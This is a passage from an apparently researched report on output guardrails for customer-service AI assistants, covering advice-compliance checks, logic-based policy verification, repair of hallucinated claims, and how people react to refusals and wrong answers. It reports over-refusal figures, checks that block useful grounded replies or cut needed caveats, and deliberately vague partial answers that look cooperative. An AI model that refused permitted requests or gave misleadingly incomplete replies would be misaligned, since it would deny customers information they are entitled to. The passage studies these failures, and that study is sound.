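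To test the check, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier consultations. They initially agreed on 80% of the turns. Vedadi and colleagues then averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed most often, which removed some of the hard disagreements from the test. The check matched the final labels on 95.96% of turns. This accuracy means little if few of the turns contained advice. The researchers had also used these dialogues to refine the check's prompt, so the check would probably make more errors on new conversations.

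Actors then played patients in 60 scenarios. According to independent doctors, 90.0% of the AI system's consultations contained no individual medical advice. The figure was 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants under the same rule, and 71.7% for doctors with little experience. The AI system therefore gave individual advice in six consultations despite its instructions and the extra check. The study did not test the system without the check, so the result does not show how much the check contributed. The study does include a human comparison, which the financial studies lack, and its results suggest that many professionals would not meet a standard of zero violations.

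Guard models do better on openly harmful medical questions. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk questions and 7.4% of 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation model blocked 46.0% of the high-risk questions and 0.2% of the ordinary ones. However, FinGuard's cross-table shows that good results on questions do not mean the same model can check replies.

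### Legal advice

In law, as in finance, the rule depends on whether the advice applies to a particular person's circumstances. *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020) cites the American Bar Association's definition of practising law as applying legal principles and judgement to a person's circumstances or objectives. Anyone may explain how eviction works in general, but in most US states only a lawyer may tell a particular tenant how to respond to a notice.

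Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, used court decisions to test this boundary. They collected 65 cases about people who had practised law without a licence, turned each client's situation into a chatbot conversation and based the marking criteria on the judges' reasoning. The test starts from conduct a court has already ruled on, which is a firmer basis than an LLM's opinion of what counts as advice. But a computer classified the 26,910 replies from 23 models, so the results include its errors.

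The classifier labelled 58.4% of the replies as unauthorised legal practice. The researchers designed the questions to draw out such replies and used no output guardrails, so the figure doesn't measure how common these replies are in ordinary traffic or how well a guardrail works. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails using written policies from several fields. On one of its legal test sets, AWS's guardrail caught 41.7% of the conversations that broke the policy and flagged 5.0% of the acceptable ones. The open-source LLM Guard caught 44.2% and flagged none of the acceptable ones.

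How often an assistant gives legal advice also depends on the model behind it. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its Claude models to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, it compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave far more legal advice than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. A company that upgrades its model may see many more violations reach customers even if its guardrail catches the same share as before. If the share of replies that break the rule rises from 2% to 10% and the guardrail still catches 80% of them, missed violations rise from 40 to 200 in every 10,000 replies.

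## Checks that translate a written policy into logic

Some guardrails translate a company's policy into logical rules and test each reply against them with a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of rules. The method suits policies with many conditions and exceptions, which LLMs often misapply. In the main test of Amazon's commercial version, the check approved 1.8% of the bad answers but failed to confirm 85% of the good ones.

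### From a written policy to a verdict

Amazon sells the method as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its guardrails service. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it works:

1. An LLM splits the policy into passages and turns each into variables, such as the number of days since delivery, and rules that connect them.
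2. The software merges variables with the same meaning and combines all the rules.
3. People can review the rules in structured English and test them on sample questions and answers.
4. When the assistant drafts a reply, several LLMs separately translate the question and the reply into the policy's variables.
5. A solver compares the translation with the rules.

The first three steps happen once for each version of the policy, and the last two happen for every reply. The translation separates premises (the facts of the customer's case) from claims (what the reply concludes from them). AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists three main results. A claim is VALID if it follows from the rules and premises, INVALID if they contradict it, and SATISFIABLE if it could be true or false. If the LLMs disagree about the translation, the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS.

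Simple rules about dates and amounts are decidable, so the theorem about perfect guardrails does not rule out these checks. AWS describes the solving step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation into logic may contain errors.

### A refund rule with two conditions

Suppose ACME refunds an item if the customer returns it within 30 days of delivery and has not worn it. (This leaves out the condition about packaging.) The solver's notation puts each operator before the things it connects, so the rule becomes

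`(=> (and unworn (<= days 30)) refund)`

or "if the item is unworn and at most 30 days have passed, the customer gets a refund". In each case below, the assistant replies, "Yes, we will refund you."

| Customer's message | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "They came 12 days ago and I haven't worn them." | VALID | Both conditions hold |
| "They came 40 days ago and I haven't worn them." | INVALID | The deadline has passed |
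| "They came 12 days ago." | SATISFIABLE | True if the shoes are unworn, false if they are worn |

The INVALID result requires a second rule. The first one guarantees a refund within 30 days but does not rule one out later, so on its own it would make the promise on day 40 SATISFIABLE. ACME also needs

`(=> (or (not unworn) (> days 30)) (not refund))`

People reading "within 30 days" assume this second rule, but the solver can't use it unless someone writes it down. If the LLM that translates the policy omits it, the guardrail can't identify the false promise as a contradiction.

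For a SATISFIABLE reply, AWS suggests adding the missing condition, asking the customer about it or sending the reply with a caveat. ACME's assistant could say, "Yes, as long as you haven't worn them." The company's application has to make this change. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the check returns findings but does not block anything. The check also works only in US English and cannot check a reply while it streams.

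A VALID result covers only what the variables can express. In AWS's example, a student with a forged doctor's note claims to be allowed to hand in homework late. The claim might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. If ACME's assistant promised a refund and a free taxi to the post office, the refund could be VALID while the taxi went unchecked. The findings list such untranslated parts, and AWS advises companies to treat them as a warning.

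### What Amazon's 99% means

When Amazon released the product, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gave the figure in its title without describing a test. The research paper by An and colleagues reports 99.4% for a measure they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − wrongly approved answers / all decisions.

The test was built from a public collection of questions about policy documents, where many answers are correct only under certain conditions. Most of the bad answers were created by removing conditions, reversing the answer or combining contradictory ones. The check assessed 377 good and 186 bad answers three times each, using policy translations that nobody had reviewed.

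| Check | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Good answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Three LLM judges, all must agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% |

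A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. Amazon's check had an accuracy of 42.4%, measured as the share of all its decisions that were correct. An and colleagues accept this because they think that in regulated industries, approving a wrong answer is far worse than failing to confirm a good one.

The logic alone gave little advantage, as Amazon's check performed about as well as the three judges when it used one translation. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but nearly halved the number of good answers confirmed. The 1.8% is imprecise because the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four answers, each checked up to three times. An and colleagues acknowledge that their edited answers may not resemble the errors LLMs make in practice.

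At these rates, a check on 10,000 replies, 2% of them bad, would approve about 4 bad replies and 1,464 good ones, and leave 8,336 good ones unconfirmed. If ACME sent every unconfirmed reply to a human agent at £4 each, the good ones alone would cost about £33,000. In the earlier cost example, releasing every false refund promise cost only £8,000. ACME would probably do better to block only INVALID replies and add conditions to SATISFIABLE ones. The table doesn't show how well that would work, because it counts every result other than VALID as a rejection.

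An LLM can also use the solver's findings to rewrite a reply. On reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that the check found VALID from 9% to 46%. Each check takes about 5 to 15 seconds, so the four checks for an answer that needed all three rounds would take 20 to 60 seconds, not counting the time to rewrite it.

### PL-Guard: rules with probabilities

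Amazon's check turns a reply into definite facts, even when the LLM translating it is unsure. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the uncertainty. In their main version, an LLM reads the user's request and the draft reply, then judges whether each of 16 statements is true, such as "the response refuses". The software converts the model's probabilities for the words "True" and "False" into

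*p* = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

A logic program then combines these probabilities under explicit rules. In one example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the model refuses to answer. The LLM gives a probability of 0.867 that the reply is a refusal and 0.621 that the context is harmless. An unnecessary refusal requires both, so its probability is 0.867 × 0.621, or about 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system tells the model to answer. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two judgements are independent, although the same LLM made both from the same text.

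Chatterji and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. Phi-3, an older model with 14 billion parameters, wrote the replies and served as the judge. Another LLM scored the results.

| Method | Harmful requests answered (unsafe compliance) | Harmless requests refused (over-refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
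| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| LLM judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through one harmful answer and the judge let through 12, but PL-Guard refused 36 harmless requests and the judge refused 13. At these rates, if 2% of 10,000 requests were harmful, PL-Guard would let through 11 fewer harmful answers than the judge and refuse about 900 more harmless requests. PL-Guard may let through fewer harmful answers only because it is stricter, and the test does not show whether an equally strict judge would do as well.

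XSTest covers general safety, such as requests about weapons or crime, and not customer service, so the results are weak evidence of how PL-Guard would apply a refund policy. PL-Guard also took about 30 seconds per request, roughly as long as the judge, which is too slow for most support chats.

### Baggage fees, taxes and repeated requests

Logic helps most when a policy depends on facts that software can count or measure. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate four policies into logic programs. For each question, another model extracted the facts, such as the weight of each bag, without seeing the policy. A solver then worked out the answer. This system answers questions instead of checking replies, but a guardrail could compare the solver's answer with the assistant's. The table shows the range of accuracy across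 four models.

| Policy | Model reads the policy in its prompt | Model extracts facts, solver applies rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball transfers and salaries | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The three larger models all scored at least 94% on baggage fees with the solver. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the models that read the policy in the prompt answered in only about 65 tokens on average, which left little room for arithmetic. A current model that reasons at length might come much closer to the solver's results.

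All four models were equally accurate on income tax, both overall and at each of three difficulty levels, although the largest has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The remaining errors most likely came from the translated tax rules, which all four shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

The solver did not consistently improve results on workplace conduct. A rule such as "do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" is logically simple, and the hard part is judging what a message means. The same would be true of the bank's rule against investment advice, which a solver can apply only after an LLM has decided whether the reply recommends a fund.

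*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a system from the vendor Plurai, uses ordinary program code in place of formal logic. A strong LLM breaks a policy into narrow questions for a small model and writes code that combines the answers. It then invents cases where the program might depart from the policy and revises the program.

One test uses a customer-support policy on handoff. The assistant should pass the conversation to a person only if the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A small model can judge whether two messages make the same request, and code can do the counting. On 286 dialogues, this approach raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 56% to 82%. A competing automated method, AFlow, reached 86%. The same kind of program reached 91% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answering the questions. The much more expensive GPT-5.5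 scored 89% when it judged the whole policy at once, but the test is too small to show which of these last two is more accurate.

The programs also gave more consistent verdicts. On a different task, matching a user's message to items on a screen, 5% to 7% of their answers changed at least once in five runs, compared with 37% of GPT-5.5's. A consistent check is easier to test, but it may still be wrong every time. Mazza and Levi note that correctness depends on how the strong LLM reads the policy.

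### Errors in the translation and in the policy

Most of the known failures happen before the solver runs. In one of Nair and colleagues' tax cases, the smallest model copied $29,314 as $29,114, and the solver's answer was wrong by $1,956. In one of PL-Guard's failures, a user asked for another person's official record. The LLM put the probability that the request was harmful at only 6%, so the rules let the reply through. Requiring several LLMs to agree removes some of these errors, but not the ones they all make.

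*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a new Amazon service that applies automated reasoning to an assistant's tool calls and blocks those that violate a company's policy. Because the service checks actions, as with ACME's £100 limit on refunds, no LLM has to interpret the assistant's words, but the company still needs correct rules.

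Writing correct rules is hard when the policy is unclear. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy. An early passage denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later one makes exceptions, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The software turned both passages into absolute rules, so they contradicted each other. When a reply correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that a refund was due, the check returned IMPOSSIBLE, the result for contradictory premises or rules.

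The policy also offers refunds for delays of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify, and only the airline can settle that.

Several hours of human revision raised the number of good answers the check confirmed from 11 to 20 out of 44, still less than half, and cut the number of bad answers it approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. The improvement is uncertain, because a check that approves 15% of bad answers would still have about a one in 20 chance of approving none of 18. The team had also kept only about a third of the test cases separate from the revision.

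Clearer policies can help even without a solver. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of contract review, rewriting policies as explicit conditions raised an LLM's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. Results were more mixed when An and colleagues gave three LLM judges the translated rules instead of the original document. Wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, but the judges also confirmed fewer good answers, down from 304 to 259.

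### True statements that mislead

A reply can follow from a perfectly translated policy and still mislead the customer. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. The statement "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%" follows logically, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But readers will think that tariffs for other countries might rise, which the known fact doesn't support.

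People also tend to read "if" as "only if". ACME's assistant might write, "If you return the trainers unworn within 10 days, we will refund you." This is VALID because 10 days is within the 30-day limit, but a customer on day 15 may think it is too late and keep shoes that don't fit. The refund rule had a similar problem in reverse, because people assumed a second rule that the solver did not have.

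Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called "claim expansion". An LLM lists the conclusions that people are likely to draw from a statement, and the solver checks each one. The statement's score falls as the share of unsupported conclusions rises. For the trainers, the list might include "there is no refund after 10 days", which contradicts ACME's rules because they allow a refund for unworn shoes on day 15.

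Chan and colleagues argue for the remedy but do not test it, and they acknowledge that the LLM might invent irrelevant conclusions. In another of their examples, people who hear that the US central bank may raise interest rates by 0.5% reasonably infer that it may not, although this does not follow logically. Claim expansion would lower the original statement's score for this harmless inference too, so a guardrail that used it could block more good replies.

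## Experiments on blocking, cutting and rewriting replies

Deleting suspect claims from a flagged reply removes more invented content than rewriting them, but it also loses more of the reply. In the main experiment on this choice, most of the claims flagged for repair contained no errors. A drawback of blocking the whole reply is that people rate a refusal lower than a false answer, even when they doubt the answer.

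### Four versions of 916 answers

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat of Leiden University compared four treatments of the same flagged answers. The answers came from RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators had marked unsupported passages. A detector built on Llama-2, an older open model, flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. The annotators had marked unsupported passages in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers with unsupported passages, so those never reached the repair stage.

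Software split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. A second model, the verifier, compared each claim with the source and estimated the probability that the source supported it. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 50% went to repair. The researchers kept each original answer and made three repaired versions of it:

- **Cutting** deleted every claim that failed.
- **Patching** replaced a failed claim with the most similar passage from the source, or deleted the claim if that passage also failed.
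- **Rewriting** had an LLM reword the claim. If the new wording failed, the software tried a patch, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

Before accepting any new text, the software checked it for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source, and the verifier checked the text again.

One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible prison term but no arrest date. Cutting deleted the whole claim, including the true part about the prison term. Patching inserted a sentence from the source, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

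Three LLM judges then checked every version for unsupported passages. The table shows how much of the answers was kept and the share of answers in which each judge found at least one unsupported passage.

| Treatment | Text kept | Claims kept | Judged bad by Qwen | Judged bad by Llama | Judged bad by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Cutting | 64.3% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
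| Patching | about 75% | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges put the treatments in the same order. Cutting left the fewest bad answers and the least text, and rewriting left the most of both. However, the rewriting treatment reworded only 913 of the 3,014 failed claims. It patched 459 and deleted the other 1,642 (54% of the total).

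The amount of text kept is a poor measure of whether a reader could use it. In an answer about a restaurant, patching replaced a claim about the stylish atmosphere with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The study counts the replacement as retained content, although it is unrelated to the original claim.

Another answer explained how to change a setting but directed the reader to a page's "Default browser" section, which the source calls "Web browser". Rewriting corrected the name, while cutting removed the step, and instructions with a missing step may be no more useful than instructions with a wrong one. Similarly, if the guardrail cut only the false 60-day limit from ACME's trainers reply, the customer would still read that returns are free, but would see no deadline and might post the shoes on day 40.

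### How often repair changes a good answer

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the verifier's decisions with the annotators' marks on the 6,921 claims they could match to the original text. The verifier caught 86% of the unsupported claims (a recall of 0.858), but about 60% of the claims it flagged were in fact supported (a precision of 0.401). It wrongly flagged 27% of the supported claims.

A different threshold would not have helped much. When the researchers flagged only claims with a probability below 10%, precision rose to 0.464 and recall fell to 0.789.

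Repair changed 147 of the 176 clean answers (83.5%). In those 147, cutting removed about 30% of the text on average, and rewriting removed about 12%.

These clean answers made up only a fifth of the flagged ones because about 35% of RAGTruth's answers are bad. If a company's system had the same error rates but only 2% of its 10,000 replies were bad, it would edit about 154 bad replies and 820 good ones, so five out of six edits would be unnecessary. The damage that each treatment does to good replies would matter more to this company than it did in the experiment, which counts against cutting.

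All three judges rank the treatments in the same order but differ on how much they help. Cutting lowered the share of bad answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. The Qwen judge is the same model as the verifier, so it may make the same mistakes and exaggerate the improvement. All three judges were also far too strict. Before any repair, they flagged unsupported content in 74% to 98% of the answers that the annotators had marked as clean. If a repair lowers the judged rate on those answers, it may have removed an error that the annotators overlooked, or it may have deleted a sound sentence that the judge had wrongly flagged.

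The measure favours cutting, because a shorter answer gives a judge fewer passages to object to. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that deleting enough text can make a system's score arbitrarily good. They did not ask people which version they would prefer, and they do not recommend any treatment over the others.

### Corrections that introduce errors

Rewriting a reply can also turn a correct claim into a false one. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a loop in which a verifier checks an assistant's medical answers against clinical guidelines and a second component rewrites whatever fails. The loop usually needed one or two rounds, after which the same verifier flagged no claims in 96.2% to 98.8% of the final answers.

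An audit of 160 cases showed less favorable results. In 59 of them the original claim was a true hallucination, and the loop fully corrected 38 of these, weakened 8, left 6 unresolved and introduced new harm in 4. In another 15 cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewrite made it wrong.

The loop still did more good than harm. The audit counted 284 true hallucinations in the first drafts and 49 genuine errors among the rejected claims left in the final answers, a nearly sixfold reduction that the study rounds up to an order of magnitude. But the final answers also contained 27 rejected claims that had been correct before the loop rewrote them, which a company would miss if it scored only the first drafts.

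Correcting a reply more than once seems to add little. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which tested an assistant for a scientific facility, nearly all the improvement in grounding came from the first round. Further rounds changed the answers without making them better supported. Most queries took 50 to 150 seconds, which a facility's staff might tolerate but a customer with a simple product question would not.

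### Where compliance, sound advice and grounding pull apart

Even a perfectly accurate check can cause trouble when one goal requires text that another forbids. Suppose a bank customer asks what a fund costs, and the assistant replies, "The fund charges 0.2% a year. The value of your investment can go down as well as up." The bank's rules require the second sentence, but the fact sheet in the prompt doesn't contain it. The source supports only one of the two claims, so the grounding score is 0.5, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 blocks the reply. A guardrail that cuts unsupported sentences would do worse, because it would delete the warning and send a reply that breaks the bank's rules.

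Whether this happens depends on how the company words the check. Under a prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of safety and hallucination detection, the judge fails any answer that adds information beyond the source. Under a prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), extra details count as hallucinations only if they are false or contradict the reference answer, so the judge would let the warning through. It might also let through an invented offer of a free taxi to the post office if it had no information showing that the offer was false.

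A grounding check can remove a required disclaimer if the wording isn't in the source text. This follows from how the checks work, but none of these experiments counted how often it happens. A bank can avoid it by adding the wording to the source text, or by having ordinary software insert it after the grounding check.

Optional warnings are harder to protect because nobody has written them down in advance. For example, a customer might ask how to close a fixed-term savings account when the bank's help page says only, "Open Settings and tap Close account." The assistant repeats this instruction and adds, "Closing early can cost you interest." A guardrail that cuts unsupported claims will delete the warning because the help page doesn't mention interest. The remaining reply is accurate and fully grounded, but following it could cost the customer money.

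Two studies have measured part of this problem. The cardiology audit found 11 claims that were medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the loop weakened them until the verifier stopped rejecting them. When the Leiden repairs cut a clean answer, they removed an average of 2.69 claims. Neither study recorded how many of the weakened or removed claims were caveats, so the extra risk to the reader is still a hypothesis.

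A guardrail can keep useful caveats by accepting some inferences and rejecting others. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a study of medical notes, accepts a statement that a trained clinician would reasonably infer from the patient's symptoms, but rejects a specific drug or dose with no equivalent in the source. A bank could similarly accept general cautions and reject unsupported figures and promises. But a false caution can also do harm, for example by leading a customer to believe that the deadline for a refund has passed when it hasn't.

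A ban on advice can keep customers from seeing a fact they need. For example, a customer might write, "I'm saving for a house deposit in two years. Is your share fund right for me?" The fact sheet recommends holding the fund for at least five years, so the assistant drafts, "The fund is meant for at least five years, so it doesn't suit a two-year goal." The draft is accurate and grounded, and it would discourage a risky purchase. But it also applies the fact sheet to one person's circumstances, so a strict compliance check blocks it. The customer instead reads "I can't give financial advice" and may buy the fund anyway. Sending only the fact sheet's recommendation would tell the customer nearly as much, and a bank could approve that wording in advance.

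This is the best measured of the conflicts, though mostly on questions rather than replies. In the Bloomberg tests, ShieldGemma flagged a third of ordinary business questions once its prompt covered financial advice. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt placed them in a criminal-law setting. Even telling a model that the user had legal authority made it refuse more. An output guardrail cannot restore information that the model has declined to give, so a company that tightens both the model's instructions and the guardrail may lose useful answers at both stages. These tests counted refusals but did not track what people did after receiving one.

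Approved text can also become a recommendation when the assistant quotes only part of it. For example, a fact sheet might say that a fund fell by 20% two years ago, rose by 12% last year and charges 0.2%. If a customer asks which fund to choose and the assistant replies, "This fund rose 12% last year and charges only 0.2%," the reply implicitly recommends the fund. Both figures are right, but the reply leaves out the earlier fall, and someone who invested two years ago would still be down 10.4%.

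A grounding check will normally pass a reply that quotes its source selectively. The prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* explicitly allows incomplete answers, as long as the source supports what they contain. The closest tests, BlackRock's on advice spread over several turns, did not cover selective quotation. A bank could deal with the most obvious cases by requiring performance figures to appear together, since software can easily check that a reply with last year's gain also contains the previous year's loss. Writing a rule for every other omission that could influence a customer's choice is much harder.

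### How people react to refusals

When a guardrail withholds a reply, the customer usually receives a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 599 people in the United States reacted to refusals. Each person read 18 general questions with prewritten replies. One group received nine true answers and nine false ones. In the other groups, refusals replaced two or four of the answers. Some refusals gave no reason, and others gave the reason that the AI had found too little relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

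Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they were not completely deceived.

The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Number of refusals in 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's averages imply a score of about 3.0 for a false answer, so replacing one with an explained refusal would lower satisfaction by about 1.1 points even when refusals are rare. A guardrail that blocked every false answer and nothing else would still lower the average rating. A company that adjusts its guardrail's threshold to raise customers' ratings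 of individual replies will tend to let more false answers through.

After all 18 replies, however, the five groups gave the system as a whole similar ratings for competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. But people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused, and they were worse than others at telling true answers from false ones.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people put more trust in a system's answers when it sometimes refuses. They found no such effect, but the design gave participants no reason for more trust, because refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers and half the remaining answers were false in every group. A working guardrail should stop a larger share of bad replies than good ones, and customers might notice the improvement over time. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a customer who has lost a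 refund because of a false answer may wish the assistant had refused.

Some real systems refuse much more often than the ones in this experiment. In a test that Nahar and colleagues cite, a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but it refused 57% of the answerable questions. At that rate, explaining each refusal would probably do little to improve customer satisfaction.

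The wording of a refusal also matters. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate 3,840 replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful, depending on the person's motive. Each participant received a motive to imagine, such as collecting classic jokes for a book or looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. The researchers compared a full answer with four ways of holding back:

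- a bare refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related information
- a partial answer, which gives general information without the specific details and never mentions that it is leaving anything out

People liked the full answer best, even when they were imagining a harmful motive. Among the other replies, the partial answer lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction the least, by less than half as much as a bare refusal. Refusals that gave a reason or offered an alternative fell in between. Whether the reply matched people's expectations mattered most, and the motive made almost no difference.

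Language models rarely gave partial answers on their own. Zheng and colleagues tested reward models, which developers use to score replies during training, and these often gave partial answers the lowest scores. A company that wants partial answers will therefore probably have to write them itself or prompt the model for them.

Partial answers can mislead customers in a way that satisfaction scores do not measure. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. A bank customer who asks whether to buy a fund might read three sentences about charges and risk and assume that the bank has answered the question. It would be safer for the assistant to give the same general information, say that it cannot recommend a fund, and offer a handoff. Neither experiment tested that combination, or handoff on its own, even though handoff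 is the only alternative that could still get the customer a full answer.

### How people react to wrong advice

Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues published a study of shopping assistants in August 2026, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. The researchers first interviewed 25 people in 15 European countries who had received incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then had 590 people from the same countries read a short scenario in which an assistant gave either an accurate product recommendation or an invented one.

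Participants who read the invented recommendation rated the service's violation of their expectations at 4.48 on average, compared with 2.18 among those who read the accurate one. The difference is large, but it mainly confirms that people regard wrong advice as a failure when they recognise it.

Abbas and colleagues modelled how a wrong answer might affect customers' willingness to come back. People who felt let down became more sceptical and checked more, and those who did so tended to think the assistant less competent and to adjust their trust in it more. Those who adjusted their trust more were less willing to use the assistant again or buy the product, and more likely to complain about it to others. Once the model included this adjustment, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

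This chain is less certain than the difference in scores. The researchers assigned the recommendations at random but could not assign trust, so something else might explain both a person's loss of trust and their reluctance to buy. The participants also reported what they intended to do about an imaginary purchase, so the study can't provide the cost of releasing a bad reply, which the threshold rule requires. To estimate that cost, a shop would have to compare the later purchases of real customers who had received wrong advice with those of similar customers who had not.

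Some participants also saw a notice intended to make the system more transparent, but it did not significantly reduce the effect of the wrong recommendation. Interviewees generally wanted the company to fix the cause of the error and thought apologies and broad explanations were less useful. The researchers suggest answering from approved sources, disclosing uncertainty and offering human help, but did not test these remedies against each other.

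Nahar's participants were fairly satisfied with false answers, while those in the shopping study reacted badly to one. This may be because Nahar and colleagues revealed which answers were false only after the experiment, whereas the scores in the shopping study suggest that most people recognised the invented recommendation as wrong. If so, the survey at the end of a support chat comes too early to measure the damage. A customer wrongly told that returns are open for 60 days may well give the assistant full marks, and change their mind only when ACME sends the parcel back.

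## Reports from assistants in use

Companies that run output checks on live assistants describe their designs at length but publish few counts showing how well the checks work. The best-documented live trial tested an assistant without a separate output guardrail, and its results are mostly evidence for training the model to make fewer unsupported claims.

### DoorDash's two-tier check

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DoorDash's assistant for its delivery couriers, whom the company calls Dashers. The software summarizes the problem from the conversation, finds similar past cases and adds the help articles that resolved them to the model's prompt. The model then drafts a reply, which goes through one or two checks.

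The cheap check slides a window along the articles and measures how similar each stretch of text is in meaning to the reply. If the reply closely matches an article, it goes to the Dasher. Otherwise, an LLM evaluator receives the reply, the articles and the conversation, and judges whether the reply is grounded, coherent with the earlier conversation and compliant with company policy. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated guardrail, but it was too slow and expensive.

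When a reply fails the check, the software can generate a new one, but this adds delay. Jia and colleagues suggest handing these conversations to human agents instead, since relatively few replies are bad.

As Jia and colleagues describe the system, a reply that resembles an article never goes through the compliance check. They write that a reply must pass every test before the user sees it, but the only first-tier test they describe is similarity. Text copied from an approved article will usually comply. But a reply can score high on similarity and still contain a wrong number, as in ACME's case, or leave out the one condition that matters to this Dasher.

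DoorDash credits the guardrail with reducing hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%, but it published no counts or method for either figure. The 99% is also hard to attribute to the guardrail alone, because the evaluator receives only the replies that the similarity check has flagged. The similarity check would have to flag at least 99% of those compliance issues, although it does not test for compliance. DoorDash was also improving its articles, retrieval and prompts, which may explain part of the reduction.

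It takes a lot of data to establish a 99% fall in severe issues. Suppose reviewers found 100 severe issues before the change and one after it, in samples of equal size. The true fall could still be as low as about 94%, because one case is too few to estimate the later rate precisely. If one reply in 1,000 originally had a severe issue, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 replies from each period to reach those counts.

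### DoorDash's later accounts

In January 2026, DoorDash reported another 90% fall in hallucinations, this time from changing the model's input. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that misread fields or suggested nonexistent policies because it had to work from raw logs and tool results. The team added a layer that turns this material into a structured summary. They tested dozens of versions on simulated customers and counted the hallucinations using an LLM judge calibrated against human labels.

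The 90% figure applies to the simulations. Warne and colleagues say the improvement carried over to live traffic but give no live figures. They built the test from known failures and revised the summary repeatedly against it, so the final version may suit those cases better than new ones. They describe no live output check and don't mention whether the two-tier check is still running. They use "guardrails" to mean pass rates that a new version has to maintain in simulation before release.

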